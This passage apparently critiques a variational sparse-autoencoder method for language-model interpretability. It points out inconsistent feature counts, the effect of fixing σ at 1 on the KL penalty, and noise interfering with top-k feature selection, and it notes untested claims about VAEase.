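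This is limited evidence from one layer of one small model. The feature counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives the total as 2,048, but a histogram for the ordinary SAE includes 6,970 features.

The design also fixes σ at 1, so it loses an ordinary VAE's ability to reduce σ for the dimensions it needs. The KL penalty then becomes ½μ² per feature, which pulls every mean towards zero, including those of features the model does not select. Baker and Li attribute the inactive features to this pull. The noise can also interfere with the selection. If all 2,048 means were zero and k were 64, noise alone would put the selected values above about 1.9. A feature needs a mean well above that to be selected reliably, and a mean of 4 already adds 8 nats to the penalty before weighting.

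VAEase avoids this problem by learning σ for each input. No one has tested whether the few active dimensions that Lu and colleagues counted on language-model activations are easier to name than SAE features, are less prone to absorption, or reappear with a new seed.
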